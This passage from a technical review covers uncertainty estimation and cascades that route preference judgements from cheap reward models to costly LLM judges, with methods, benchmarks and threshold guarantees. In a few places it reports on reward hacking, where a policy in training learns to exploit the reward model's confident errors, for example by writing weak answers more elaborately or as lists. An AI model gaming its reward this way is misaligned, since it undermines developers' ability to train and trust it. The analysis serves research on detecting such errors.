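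Xu and colleagues already run each pair of answers in both orders to cancel position bias, so a group of four answers needs 12 passes instead of 6. Verdicts that flip when the order is swapped tend to have small combined margins. For example, if the model favors the first-listed answer by 0.8 in one order and by 0.4 in the other, the combined margin is (0.8 − 0.4)/2 = 0.2. A separate test for flips therefore probably adds little to a system that already uses those margins. Swapping the order also misses every error unrelated to position. A reward model that wrongly prefers longer answers, for instance, will prefer them in either order.

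### Distance from the training data

Xu and colleagues use a pair's distance from the reward model's training data as their signal, including during reinforcement learning. They estimate this distance with a *spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process* (SNGP), a method that *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced for classifiers. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that predicts the output for a new input from nearby training examples, and its uncertainty grows as those examples get further away. An exact Gaussian process is too slow for large datasets, so SNGP approximates one in the network's last layer.

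**Random features.** The language model reads the prompt and both answers, and its hidden state at the last token is a vector *h*. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Xu and colleagues used, *h* has 4,096 entries. SNGP transforms it into a new vector:

$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_k^2}{D}}\;\cos(Wh + b)$$

*W* is a matrix of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and *b* is a vector of random angles between 0 and 2π. Both stay fixed. *D* is the number of features, also 4,096 here, and σₖ sets their overall size. With σₖ = 1, as here, φ has a length of about 1. The transformation is useful because the product of two such vectors depends on the distance between the hidden states:

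$$\phi(h)^\top \phi(h') \approx \sigma_k^2\, e^{-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2/2}$$

Identical hidden states give 1, and distant ones give nearly 0. The margin is then *g* = φ(*h*)ᵀβ. The model learns the weight vector β from preference data in the usual way, along with the weights of the language model.

**Posterior covariance.** After training, the developers freeze the weights and run through the *N* training pairs once more to compute

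$$\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

Here φᵢ is the feature vector of training pair *i*, *p*ᵢ is its label probability, *I* is the identity matrix and τ is a small constant, set to 0.001. Σ⁻¹ measures how precisely the data determine β in each direction of the feature space. Each training pair adds certainty in the direction of its feature vector. Its weight is largest, 0.25, when its label probability is 50% and falls to about 0.05 at 95%, because a small change in β has less effect on a probability near 0 or 1. Inverting the matrix gives Σ, the remaining uncertainty about β.

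**The score.** For a new pair with features φ, the variance of the margin is φᵀΣφ, and the uncertainty score is

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}$$

The formula comes from averaging the label probability over all plausible margins. Dividing the margin by *u* approximates that average well when λ = π/8, or about 0.39. Xu and colleagues set λ to 10, which makes the correction much stronger. With *g* = 2, the label probability is 88% if *u* = 1 and 80% if *u* = 1.45. Dividing by *u* changes how confident the verdict is, but never which answer wins in a given order.

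A simplified case shows that *u* rises as the number of similar training pairs falls. Suppose a new pair has the same features as *n* training pairs, each with a label probability of 50%, and no overlap with any other pair. The variance is then 1/(0.001 + 0.25*n*). *u* is 1.18 when *n* is 100, 1.34 when it is 50, 1.61 when it is 25, and 100 when it is zero. Real pairs overlap partly with many others, so their *u* values vary less. On RewardBench and RM-Bench, about 2% of pairs had a *u* above 1.45 and none had one above 10.

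This works only if the distance between hidden states reflects how different the inputs are. A network can map an unfamiliar input to almost the same hidden state as a familiar one, a failure known as *feature collapse*. SNGP counters it with *spectral normalization*, which limits how much a weight matrix can stretch any vector. In a language model, each block adds its output to its input. If the added part stretches distances by a factor of at most α, two inputs to the block remain at least 1 − α times as far apart as they were. Liu, Padhy and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, limiting every block in this way keeps distances meaningful through the whole network. Xu and colleagues apply the limit only to a linear layer in the last block and set it to 1, so the proof guarantees nothing for their reward model.

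The case for using *u* to predict errors therefore rests on measurements. The reward model's accuracy fell as *u* rose on both benchmarks, and *u* was higher on the benchmarks than on the model's training data. Adding SNGP lowered accuracy on held-out preference pairs by less than one percentage point from the ordinary pairwise model's 80.1%.

Computing φᵀΣφ adds only about 17 million multiplications per pair, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion for every token it reads. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) rates SNGP among the strongest single-model methods, with results comparable to an ensemble's using close to the computation of one forward pass. But because SNGP uses one set of learned features, it cannot represent the uncertainty between very different networks that fit the training data equally well. An ensemble can partly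 capture this uncertainty.

Measuring distance from the training data also misses the cheap model's errors on samples that resemble that data. A proof with one subtle mistake may lie close to many correct proofs. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that methods sensitive to distance might catch the reward hacking that their ensembles missed. That seems plausible for the overlong summaries, but less so for the lists. Lists made up 8% of the preference data, so a single list may not look unusual, even when half of the policy's answers are lists.

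### How to test a signal

A developer can test a signal on samples with known right answers, preferably fresh ones from the policy. If the signal is an uncertainty score, it should be higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones. One test is the AUROC, which pairs every wrong verdict with every right one and gives the share of pairs in which the wrong verdict has the higher score. Suppose three wrong verdicts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and five right ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong verdict has the higher score in 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 of the 15 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

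The other test is calibration. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, sorts verdicts into groups by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. If half the verdicts have 90% confidence but only 80% accuracy, and the other half have 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, the error is 5 percentage points.

The right test depends on the escalation rule. Rescaling the confidences without changing their order can fix calibration, but it doesn't change the AUROC, and a system that always escalates the least confident 10% will still escalate the same samples. Calibration matters if the system compares the probability of an error with the cost of calling the judge, as in Chow's rule.

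Xu and colleagues report neither measure for *u*. They give p-values for the link between uncertainty and accuracy, which are below 10⁻²⁹ on RewardBench and 10⁻¹³⁶ on RM-Bench. The link is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be weak, because even a weak link becomes highly significant over thousands of pairs.

### Comparing the methods

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of adding uncertainty to a pointwise reward model:

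- an ensemble of 20 small output networks on one frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters
- *Monte Carlo dropout*, which computes the reward 20 times, each time with a random part of the last hidden state switched off
- a Bayesian linear output layer, which computes a variance much as SNGP does, but directly from the hidden state of a frozen model.

The team started from two model families. Qwen3 is a general-purpose family with models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2 consists of Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The team trained each combination on three preference datasets, of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested it on RewardBench. To limit computation, they ran the adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

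Each method gives every answer an interval around its score, and a verdict counts as confident if the two answers' intervals do not overlap. The team ranked the methods by

$$\frac{\text{confident and right}}{\text{right} + 0.2 \times \text{wrong}} - \frac{\text{confident and wrong}}{\text{wrong} + 0.2 \times \text{right}}$$

Suppose a reward model judges 100 pairs. It gets 80 right, 60 of them confidently, and 20 wrong, 5 of them confidently. Its score is 60/84 − 5/36 = 0.58. A cascade that escalated the 35 pairs the model was not confident about would catch 15 of the 20 errors.

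The Bayesian layer scored highest in most settings but trailed the ensemble of output networks on the smallest dataset. The starting model and its size made the most difference. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when they started from a Skywork model, because they depend entirely on its hidden states. They did worse than the adapters and dropout, which adjust the language model itself, when they started from plain Qwen3. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, and *RewardUQ* argues that many of them would have benefited from starting with a model already trained to predict rewards.

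Some of that gain may come from higher accuracy. If the reward model in the example got 90 pairs right instead of 80, and was still confident in 75% of its right verdicts and 25% of its wrong ones, its score would rise from 0.58 to 0.64 even though the signal was no better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. *RewardUQ* doesn't report AUROC, which would help separate the two effects, and it doesn't test SNGP or any reinforcement learning.

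Accuracy generally improved or levelled off as models got larger, but confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct verdicts rose. Confident errors are the most troublesome for a cascade because a rule that escalates only unconfident verdicts never sends them to the judge.

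## How closely do cascades match the strong judge on fixed test sets?

On a fixed set of samples with known right answers, a cascade can match a strong judge almost exactly, but the savings vary much more. In recent tests they ranged from nothing to almost three quarters of the judge's fee, depending on how often the cheap model was as good as the judge and whether its confidence indicated when it was.

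### Jev first, GPT-6 second

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, built a cascade from two commercial models. The first, TypeSafe's Jev, takes written instructions, the material to assess and a list of allowed labels, and returns a probability for each label without writing any text. It does the job of a reward model but follows instructions as a judge does. The second was GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. In a timing test, Jev cost $0.044 per thousand judgements and took a median of 0.15 seconds, while GPT-6 cost $12.18 and took 1.89 seconds.

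To compare answers A and B, the system asks Jev twice, with the order swapped, and averages the results. If *p*₁(*x*, *y*) is the probability that Jev gives to the answer shown first, then

$$\bar p(A) = \tfrac12\big[p_1(A,B) + 1 - p_1(B,A)\big]$$

The confidence is the larger of p̄(A) and 1 − p̄(A), where p̄(A) is A's average over the two orders. Suppose A gets 0.97 when it comes first, and B gets 0.15 when B comes first, which leaves 0.85 for A. Then p̄(A) is (0.97 + 0.85)/2 = 0.91. Jev's verdict stands if the confidence is at least 0.9, as it is here. Otherwise GPT-6 decides without seeing Jev's verdict.

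The team chose the 0.9 threshold using 96 labelled pairs and froze it before looking at the results on 1,610 others. Most of these came from RewardBench, and the rest came from JudgeBench, whose pairs test objective correctness in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Held-out pairs | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
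| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31% | 41% |

Overall, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41% of its fee. It got 17 more pairs right on RewardBench and two fewer on JudgeBench, a net lead of 15 pairs. Errors in RewardBench's labels may explain some of that lead. A team member who could see neither the labels nor the models' verdicts checked the disputed items in a sample of 400 RewardBench pairs. Where Jev and GPT-6 disagreed, the checker sided with GPT-6 17 times and with Jev five times. That put GPT-6 three points ahead of Jev, although the two were about level on the benchmark under its supplied labels. The cascade therefore seems to match GPT-6, but the evidence is too weak to say that it beats it.

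JudgeBench is a more informative test than RewardBench because Jev alone scored below GPT-6 on it. The cascade closed 94% of that gap, while random routing at the same escalation rate would have closed 65%. On RewardBench, Jev alone did slightly better than GPT-6, so the percentage of the gap closed isn't meaningful.

The cascade's fee should also be compared with the fee for a cheaper judge used alone. GPT-6 was the most expensive judge in the study but not the most accurate. On 4,850 public test items, GPT-6 scored 90.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.1% at about half the fee. A developer could have saved almost as much as the cascade did just by changing judges. Doing both saved more. Putting Jev in front of GPT-5.6 gave 91.2% accuracy at 17% of GPT-6's fee, although the team picked that result using the same items it was scored on.

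Li and colleagues also ran the GPT-6 cascade live on 510 of the held-out pairs. The median wait fell from 2.10 seconds to 0.27. The slowest 5% of pairs still took at least 4.26 seconds, compared with 4.49 for GPT-6 alone. A training update has to wait for its slowest verdict, so the cascade would speed it up only slightly.

### Harder samples cost more

For a stricter test, Li and colleagues fixed the whole procedure in advance and applied it to two collections on which they expected Jev to be weak. One was 500 pairs from PPE, a benchmark for reward models, in which a single model had given both a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt. The other was 270 JudgeBench pairs with answers from a different model than before. They set each collection's threshold using 100 of its pairs, which gave 0.95 for PPE and 0.99 for JudgeBench.

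On the remaining 570 pairs, Jev scored 76.1% and GPT-6 scored 90.2%. The cascade matched GPT-6's score while escalating 74% of the pairs to it, which saved a quarter of the fee. Escalating the same share of pairs at random would have scored just under 87%. On the JudgeBench part alone, the cascade escalated 89% of the pairs and saved only 9% of the fee.

PPE is probably a better guide to reinforcement learning than RewardBench, because the answers it compares come from one model, as do the answers in a training group. On PPE, the cascade escalated 68% of pairs and saved 31%.

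Jev is less accurate than GPT-6 when reaching the right verdict takes several steps of reasoning. Both models were at least 99% accurate on RewardBench pairs where one program has a visible bug. On LiveCodeBench questions, where the judge has to trace what the code does, Jev trailed GPT-6 by 21 points. Pooled over several benchmarks, it trailed by 13 points on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles (68.4% against 95.9%). Jev's confidence was low on most of the pairs it got wrong, so the cascade sent them to GPT-6. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of the 75 errors that Jev made when it saw each pair once. For this kind of weakness, a cascade needs more judge calls but loses little accuracy.

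### Confident errors

Style is a more serious problem. RM-Bench pairs good and bad answers whose content stays the same while their style varies. When the two answers shared a style, Jev was right 85.4% of the time. When the worse answer was written more elaborately, Jev's accuracy fell to 76.6%, while GPT-6's fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. Jev's confidence also predicted its errors less well, with an AUROC of 0.76 instead of 0.84.

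A cascade with a threshold of 0.9 would score one point below GPT-6 on these misleading pairs. A threshold of 0.99 would match GPT-6 but escalate 76% of the pairs. Performance on these pairs matters for training because a policy can easily learn to write elaborately.

No confidence threshold helps when the models have no reference to check prose against. Li and colleagues took 200 general answers that people had labelled for made-up claims. Jev agreed with 53.5% of the labels and GPT-5.4, the strongest judge they tried on these answers, agreed with 56.0%, although their average confidence was 0.91 and 0.96. Jev's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.498), and escalating to GPT-5.4 would have achieved little anyway because it was hardly more accurate. Agreement rose to about 70% for both models on summaries that they could compare with the source document.

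### What the first stage needs

A cascade falls short of its judge only on the samples it keeps. With an escalation rate *q*, the shortfall is

$$a_J - a_{\text{hybrid}} = (1-q)\times(\text{judge's lead on the kept samples})$$

On the first JudgeBench set, the cascade kept 95 of the 270 pairs, and GPT-6 would have got two more of those 95 right, which accounts for the 0.7-point shortfall in the table. By the same formula, the largest share of samples a cascade can keep is the loss it can tolerate divided by the judge's lead on those samples. A cascade therefore saves money only if its first stage is nearly as good as the judge on a large share of samples and its confidence identifies those samples.

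*CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested a first stage that failed on both counts. This first stage, CLM-v0.1-8B, is an open model that chooses the answer whose *embedding* (a vector representing a text's meaning) best matches the question. It scored 54.9% on RewardBench and 47.5% on JudgeBench, where guessing gives 50%. The cascade had to retain 97% of the accuracy of its judge, Qwen3-32B, and it escalated between 92% and 100% of the samples across six benchmarks.

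Random routing would have done about as well. On RewardBench the judge scored 86.8%, so the cascade could lose 2.6 points, and CLM scored 31.9 points below the judge. Random routing could therefore have left 2.6/31.9, or 8%, of the samples to CLM, while the cascade left 7%. Calibration didn't help. Nandakishore reduced CLM's calibration error to 0.062 or less on every benchmark, but this mostly moved the model's confidence close to 50%.

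The judge in that study was also weak. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model beat it by 11 to 20 points on all five preference benchmarks, so a developer who had that reward model should not have escalated anything to the judge.

Li and colleagues compared Jev with other first stages in front of GPT-6, choosing each threshold by the same rule on the same 96 pairs:

| First stage | RewardBench: points above or below GPT-6 | Share of fee | JudgeBench: points above or below GPT-6 | Share of fee |
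|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | +1.3 | 27% | −0.7 | 67% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | +2.8 | 22% | −6.7 | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +1.2 | 16% | −7.4 | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.5 | 14% | −4.4 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.1 | 62% | −0.7 | 98% |

The Skywork row is the closest to the usual hybrid reward, because Skywork is an ordinary pointwise reward model and the system escalated pairs when its score margin was below 4. This worked very well on RewardBench. On JudgeBench, the system escalated 66% of the pairs and reached about 86% accuracy. Skywork alone scored 71% on the full JudgeBench set, so escalating a random 66% of the pairs would have reached roughly the same accuracy. I'd expect the margin of a model trained on preferences to catch its errors of taste but miss its errors of reasoning.

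GPT-4.1 mini had the opposite problem. Its cascade was accurate, but the model's confidence so rarely exceeded the threshold that GPT-6 judged nearly all of JudgeBench.

### When the judge repeats the mistake

Even when the first stage's confidence is informative, a cascade needs a judge that gets different samples wrong than the first stage does. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch paired Jev with three low-priced judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models scored essays, chatbot replies and other texts against individual criteria, in nine collections with human ratings. The study measured the 96% overlap in confident errors on Jev's 12 most confident errors in each of seven collections. The overlap was 95% with more expensive models from the same three companies.

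As a result, the cascades gained almost nothing in accuracy. Even with the threshold chosen on the test data, none beat the best single model by more than 2.7 points. When the team set thresholds on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the Jev cascades were less accurate than the best single model in six of the nine collections. In seven collections, however, a cascade matched the best of the three judges for less than half its cost.

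The results with GPT-6 look better but show the same pattern. Jev output a confidence of 1 on 2,332 of the 4,850 public items and was wrong on about 51 of those. GPT-6 made all but one or two of the same errors. These shared errors limit the cascade's accuracy, but the cascade still matches GPT-6 because they lower both scores equally.

Some of these errors may be due to disputed or unsupported labels. In the collections with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident mistakes were on items where the raters disagreed. Li and colleagues found that the evidence didn't support the labels on 24 of 26 factual questions that Jev and GPT-6 had both apparently got wrong. Both studies support using cascades to cut costs, but they give little reason to expect cascades to beat a good judge.

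### Setting the threshold from a few labels

To choose the 0.9 threshold, the developers ran both models on a small labelled set, simulated the cascade at several thresholds, and took the lowest one at which the cascade's accuracy was no more than two points below the judge's. This is a *point-estimate* rule, because it treats the accuracy loss measured on the small set as the true loss.

The same rule failed when the judge was GPT-5.6. It set the threshold at 0.7, and the cascade lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench, which had supplied only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs. When Li and colleagues repeatedly drew small labelled sets from their data, the cascade lost more than two points on the remaining pairs in 40–50% of draws, and adding labels didn't help. The rule takes the cheapest threshold that seems acceptable, which uses up the whole allowed loss and leaves no margin for an unlucky sample.

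In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, Nandakishore (2026) found a similar result with Laya, a small open model that returns label probabilities as Jev does. The threshold was meant to hold the error rate among accepted verdicts to 10%. On new cases it did better than random escalation, but the error rate exceeded 10% for both versions of the model.

A safer rule allows for the size of the labelled set. For each labelled pair *i*, let *d*ᵢ be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the judge is right, and 0 otherwise. The rule accepts a threshold only if

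$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} \ge -0.02$$

where d̄ is the average of these values, *s* their standard deviation and *n* the number of pairs. The left side is an approximate 95% lower confidence bound on the cascade's advantage over the judge. On the 100 PPE pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, so it would have passed the first rule. Its lower bound was −4.3 points, and the team moved to 0.95, which lost none.

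With about 100 labels, this rule cut the chance of losing more than two points to about 5%. Using separate thresholds for RewardBench and JudgeBench cut it to 0.6%. These figures come from resampling a single pool of data, so they are weak evidence of performance on new kinds of data.

The bound is also only approximate, and it is least reliable when the cascade appears to match the judge. If the two are equally right on all 100 pairs, *s* and the lower bound are both zero, even though uncertainty remains. A cascade that loses 3% of pairs in the long run would show no losses in 100 pairs about one time in 20.

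### What *Trust or Escalate* guarantees

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use an exact bound. The user chooses a tolerable rate of disagreement with people, α, and a probability of failure, δ. The procedure returns a confidence threshold λ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$P(\text{verdict agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The δ covers the risk that the labelled samples happen to be unrepresentative. The procedure has four steps:

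1. Collect human preferences on a few hundred samples and run the first model on them.
2. Start with a very high threshold. Count the verdicts that pass it and how many of them disagree with the human label.
3. Compute the highest true disagreement rate that would still give so few disagreements with probability δ.
4. If that rate is at most α, lower the threshold and repeat. At the first failure, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

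Suppose α and δ are both 10%. At a threshold of 0.95, 100 verdicts pass and 5 of them disagree with people. The upper bound on the true disagreement rate is 9.1%, so the threshold is acceptable. At 0.90, 200 verdicts pass and 16 disagree. The measured rate is 8%, which a point-estimate rule would accept, but the upper bound is about 11%, so the procedure stops and keeps 0.95.

Testing many thresholds would normally raise the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The fixed order prevents this because the procedure can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, and the probability of that is at most δ.

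For a cascade, the developers repeat the procedure for each later model, using only the labelled samples that the earlier models left undecided. With three models, each gets a third of δ. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the stages' rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If the last model isn't confident enough either, the system gives no verdict.

Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on pairs of summaries, with 500 labelled pairs, δ = 10% and a target of 90% agreement. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the cascade met the target 90.8% of the time, while GPT-4 with a point-estimate threshold met it 47.5% of the time. However, the cascade gave no verdict on 44% of the pairs.

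On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair, because the team estimated confidence by prompting each model five times with different examples of human preferences and averaging the answers. With a single prompt, the cascade cost 35% less than GPT-4 and still met its target, with slightly lower coverage.

The guarantee covers the cascade's agreement with people on accepted samples, not its agreement with the strong judge. For a hybrid reward, though, developers could calibrate with the judge's verdicts instead of human labels. The same calculation would then limit how often the reward model contradicts the judge on the samples it keeps, and the judge would score the rest. Calibration would need a few hundred judge calls.

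### The 2026 successors

Three later papers extend the method. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) question the method's assumption that disagreement falls steadily as confidence rises. With GPT-4 as judge, they found ranges where higher confidence came with lower agreement. They therefore train a small network on the probabilities the judge gives with different sets of examples, to rank verdicts that people agree with above the others.

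In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study choosing the best of many answers, where the relation between confidence and agreement is more uneven. They split the choice into two steps. The first keeps a shortlist just long enough that, at least 90% of the time, it contains the answer people prefer. The second picks the leading answer on the shortlist if its margin exceeds a threshold, which is set so that this choice is right 90% of the time. Together the steps aim for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% agreement. With ten summaries to choose from and Qwen2.5-72B as judge, the method met this target in 96% of trials and gave a verdict on 64% of prompts. A single threshold met the target in 73% of trials and gave a verdict on 50% of prompts.

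That 73% is puzzling because an uneven relation alone doesn't explain why the guarantee failed so often. Unevenness should make the original procedure stop early and accept fewer samples, but the argument about the first bad threshold holds for a curve of any shape.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a web search for evidence when the judge is uncertain. The judge then evaluates the sample again with that evidence, and the system passes the sample to a person only if the judge is still uncertain.

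### Why training breaks the guarantee

All these methods assume that the labelled samples and the later ones are independent draws from the same source. Some departures from this assumption do little harm. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another, and the cascade still met its targets more than 90% of the time, though none of these chatbots had been trained against it.

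In reinforcement learning, the policy learns to write more of the answers that the reward model confidently overrates, because the cascade accepts those scores. The error rate among accepted scores can then rise even though the reward model and the threshold haven't changed.

The RM-Bench results show how large the effect could be. Among Jev's verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, 1.5% were wrong when the better answer was more elaborate, and 7.9% were wrong when the worse answer was more elaborate. If the worse answer is more elaborate in 10% of accepted pairs and the better answer is more elaborate in the rest, the error rate is 2.1%. If the policy learns to make weak answers more elaborate and that share rises to 60%, the error rate rises to 5.3%, and a threshold calibrated for 3% would no longer meet its target.

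Developers can recalibrate on fresh answers, but the labelled set has to include comparisons on which the reward model was confident. The cascade never sends those to the judge, so its ordinary judge calls don't provide labels for them. Taking only one comparison per prompt is also safer, because comparisons from the same prompt are not independent.

Each recalibration can fail, so ten of them with δ = 10% could produce one bad threshold on average. Setting δ to 1% each time keeps the total risk at 10% but requires more labels. With α = 10% and no disagreements, the minimum rises from 22 accepted samples to 44. Even then, each threshold is guaranteed only for the policy that generated the calibration answers, and the next update replaces that policy.

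## Can one model decide when to reason before it judges?

A single language model can serve as both the reward model and the judge in a cascade. When asked which of two answers is better, it can name one in its first token, which takes about as much compute as scoring with a reward model, or it can write out its reasoning first, as a judge does. Several systems from 2026 use one model trained to do both. The model gives a quick verdict on every pair, and a *gate*, usually a threshold on its confidence, determines whether it goes on to reason and give a second verdict.

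Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, timed both modes of an 8-billion-parameter model. A quick verdict took 0.12 seconds and a reasoned one took 27 seconds. Total judging time therefore depends almost entirely on how often the model reasons and at what length.

### Confidence from the first token

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, built their model on Qwen3-14B. The prompt asks for an initial verdict, A or B, then a comparison of the two answers, then a final verdict. The gate uses the log-probability margin between the two verdict tokens:

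$$c = \big|\log P(\text{A}) - \log P(\text{B})\big|$$

If the margin *c* is at least 5, the model keeps its initial verdict and stops after one token. At a margin of 5, one verdict is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the other, so its probability is 99.3%.

The team first fine-tuned the model to output the right verdict on preference data, then used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning. During this second stage, the model could learn to repeat its initial verdict and justify it, so the team included every pair twice, once with the initial verdict forced to A and once with it forced to B. The reward is +1 if the final verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong, so in one copy of each pair the model has to overturn the initial verdict to earn the +1.

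The margin separates easy pairs from hard ones, but it greatly overstates the model's accuracy. Above the threshold, a calibrated model would be wrong on less than 1% of pairs, but the quick verdict was wrong on 3.0% of RewardBench pairs, 12.5% of RM-Bench pairs and 22.9% of JudgeBench pairs. Below the threshold, the error rates were 19.0%, 37.3% and 42.9%.

### A second confidence measure

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 20,000 preference pairs. They first trained only the first output token. A Bradley-Terry loss raised the probability of the right letter relative to the wrong one, and a second term penalized any probability on other tokens. In the next stage, they added the word "tie" after the prompt as a signal to reason, and trained the reasoning with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for output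 in the wrong format.

Their gate combines two measures. *Intuition confidence* is the difference between the probabilities of A and B. *Token confidence* is the average of −log *P* over the 20 most likely tokens other than the verdicts A and B, so it falls when the model gives those tokens noticeable probability. The team set each threshold to the measure's average on training pairs that the model had judged correctly. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the threshold for intuition confidence was 0.64, or a split of about 82% to 18%. The threshold for token confidence was 15.1, or a typical probability of about one in 3.6 million for each of the 20 tokens.

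The paper's rule is to reason only when both measures are below their thresholds, but its results don't fit that rule. Such a gate would reason on fewer pairs than a gate using either measure alone, so it should save more tokens, yet the combined gate saved fewer than either one. The results look more like those of a gate that reasons when either measure is low, unless the single-measure gates used different thresholds.

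### Agreement between samples

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, present E-GRM, which measures uncertainty by generating five short answers with different sampling settings. If at least four agree, it outputs that answer. Otherwise it writes several chains of reasoning, and a small separate scoring model picks the best. An appendix describes a different test for when to reason, which checks whether the model's first answer already contains reasoning, so it is unclear which test produced which results.

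The team used the agreement test to sort training prompts into easy and hard ones. They fine-tuned the model to answer the easy ones directly and to reproduce a teacher model's reasoning on the hard ones. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on preferred and rejected responses, using a reward based on the scoring model's ratings and whether the final answer was right.

Agreement is a reasonable signal for a mathematics problem, where guesses rarely coincide, but a much weaker one for a choice between A and B. Five coin flips produce at least four matching results 37.5% of the time, so a judge guessing at random would often pass. The other two systems use verdict probabilities, which carry the same information without the sampling noise and need only one forward pass.

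### Accuracy kept and tokens saved

CAMEL and Fast-Slow Thinking RM each report results for one trained model when it never reasons, when a gate decides whether it reasons, and when it always reasons. The table gives the share of the accuracy gap between never and always reasoning that the gate recovers. This is the recovery fraction with the reasoning mode as the judge. The last column divides it by the share of reasoning tokens used. Choosing which pairs to reason about at random would give a ratio of about 1.

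| | Never reason | Gated | Always reason | Gap kept | Tokens saved | Gap kept ÷ tokens spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL 14B, RewardBench | 90.5% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 83% | about 59% | 2.0 |
| CAMEL 14B, RM-Bench | 74.8% | 81.9% | 84.2% | 76% | about 48% | 1.5 |
| CAMEL 14B, JudgeBench | 65.2% | 69.1% | 71.6% | 61% | about 31% | 0.9 |
| Fast-Slow 8B, RewardBench | 87.5% | 92.0% | 91.9% | 102% | 39% | 1.7 |
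| Fast-Slow 8B, RM-Bench | 80.3% | 87.9% | 88.2% | 96% | 22% | 1.2 |
| Fast-Slow 8B, JudgeBench | 65.1% | 73.0% | 72.4% | 108% | 6% | 1.1 |

The token savings for CAMEL are estimates. Zhu and colleagues give token counts for three thresholds but show the count for constant reasoning only in a graph, so the savings in the table are calculated as if the most confident pairs would each need as many tokens as the next most confident group. Accuracies in their threshold results are higher than in their main results on RewardBench and RM-Bench (84.9% instead of 81.9% on RM-Bench) but lower on JudgeBench (67.1% instead of 69.1%), probably because one set counts every pair equally and the other averages over categories. Counting by pair changes the results little, with the gate keeping about 95% of the gap on RewardBench and 74% on RM-Bench.

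The gated 8-billion-parameter Fast-Slow model averaged 84.3% over the three benchmarks, compared with 84.2% when it always reasoned, and used 22.5% fewer tokens. The second confidence measure adds little accuracy, since the model averaged 84.1% with intuition confidence alone and used 41% fewer tokens. A developer would probably prefer that gate, because it nearly doubles the saving and lowers the average by only a quarter of a point.

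The gates are least useful on JudgeBench, where the quick verdicts are weakest. CAMEL's gate did no better there than choosing at random which pairs to reason about, although the benchmark has only about 620 pairs. Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 increased token use by 31% and lowered accuracy from 67.1% to 66.0%.

The never-reason figures also overstate the value of reasoning, because neither model is a strong reward model. CAMEL's reinforcement learning trains only the reasoning and the final verdict, not the quick verdict. Zhu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the same base model to give only a verdict. That model averaged 79.2%, compared with 76.8% for CAMEL's quick verdicts and 81.1% for gated CAMEL. On RM-Bench, it scored 83.5%, while gated CAMEL scored 81.9% and wrote about 500 tokens of reasoning per pair. The Skywork-V2 reward model built on Qwen3-8B averages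 83.2% without reasoning, only 1.1 points below the gated Fast-Slow model. It needed far more preference data, but a developer can download the trained model without having to collect that data.

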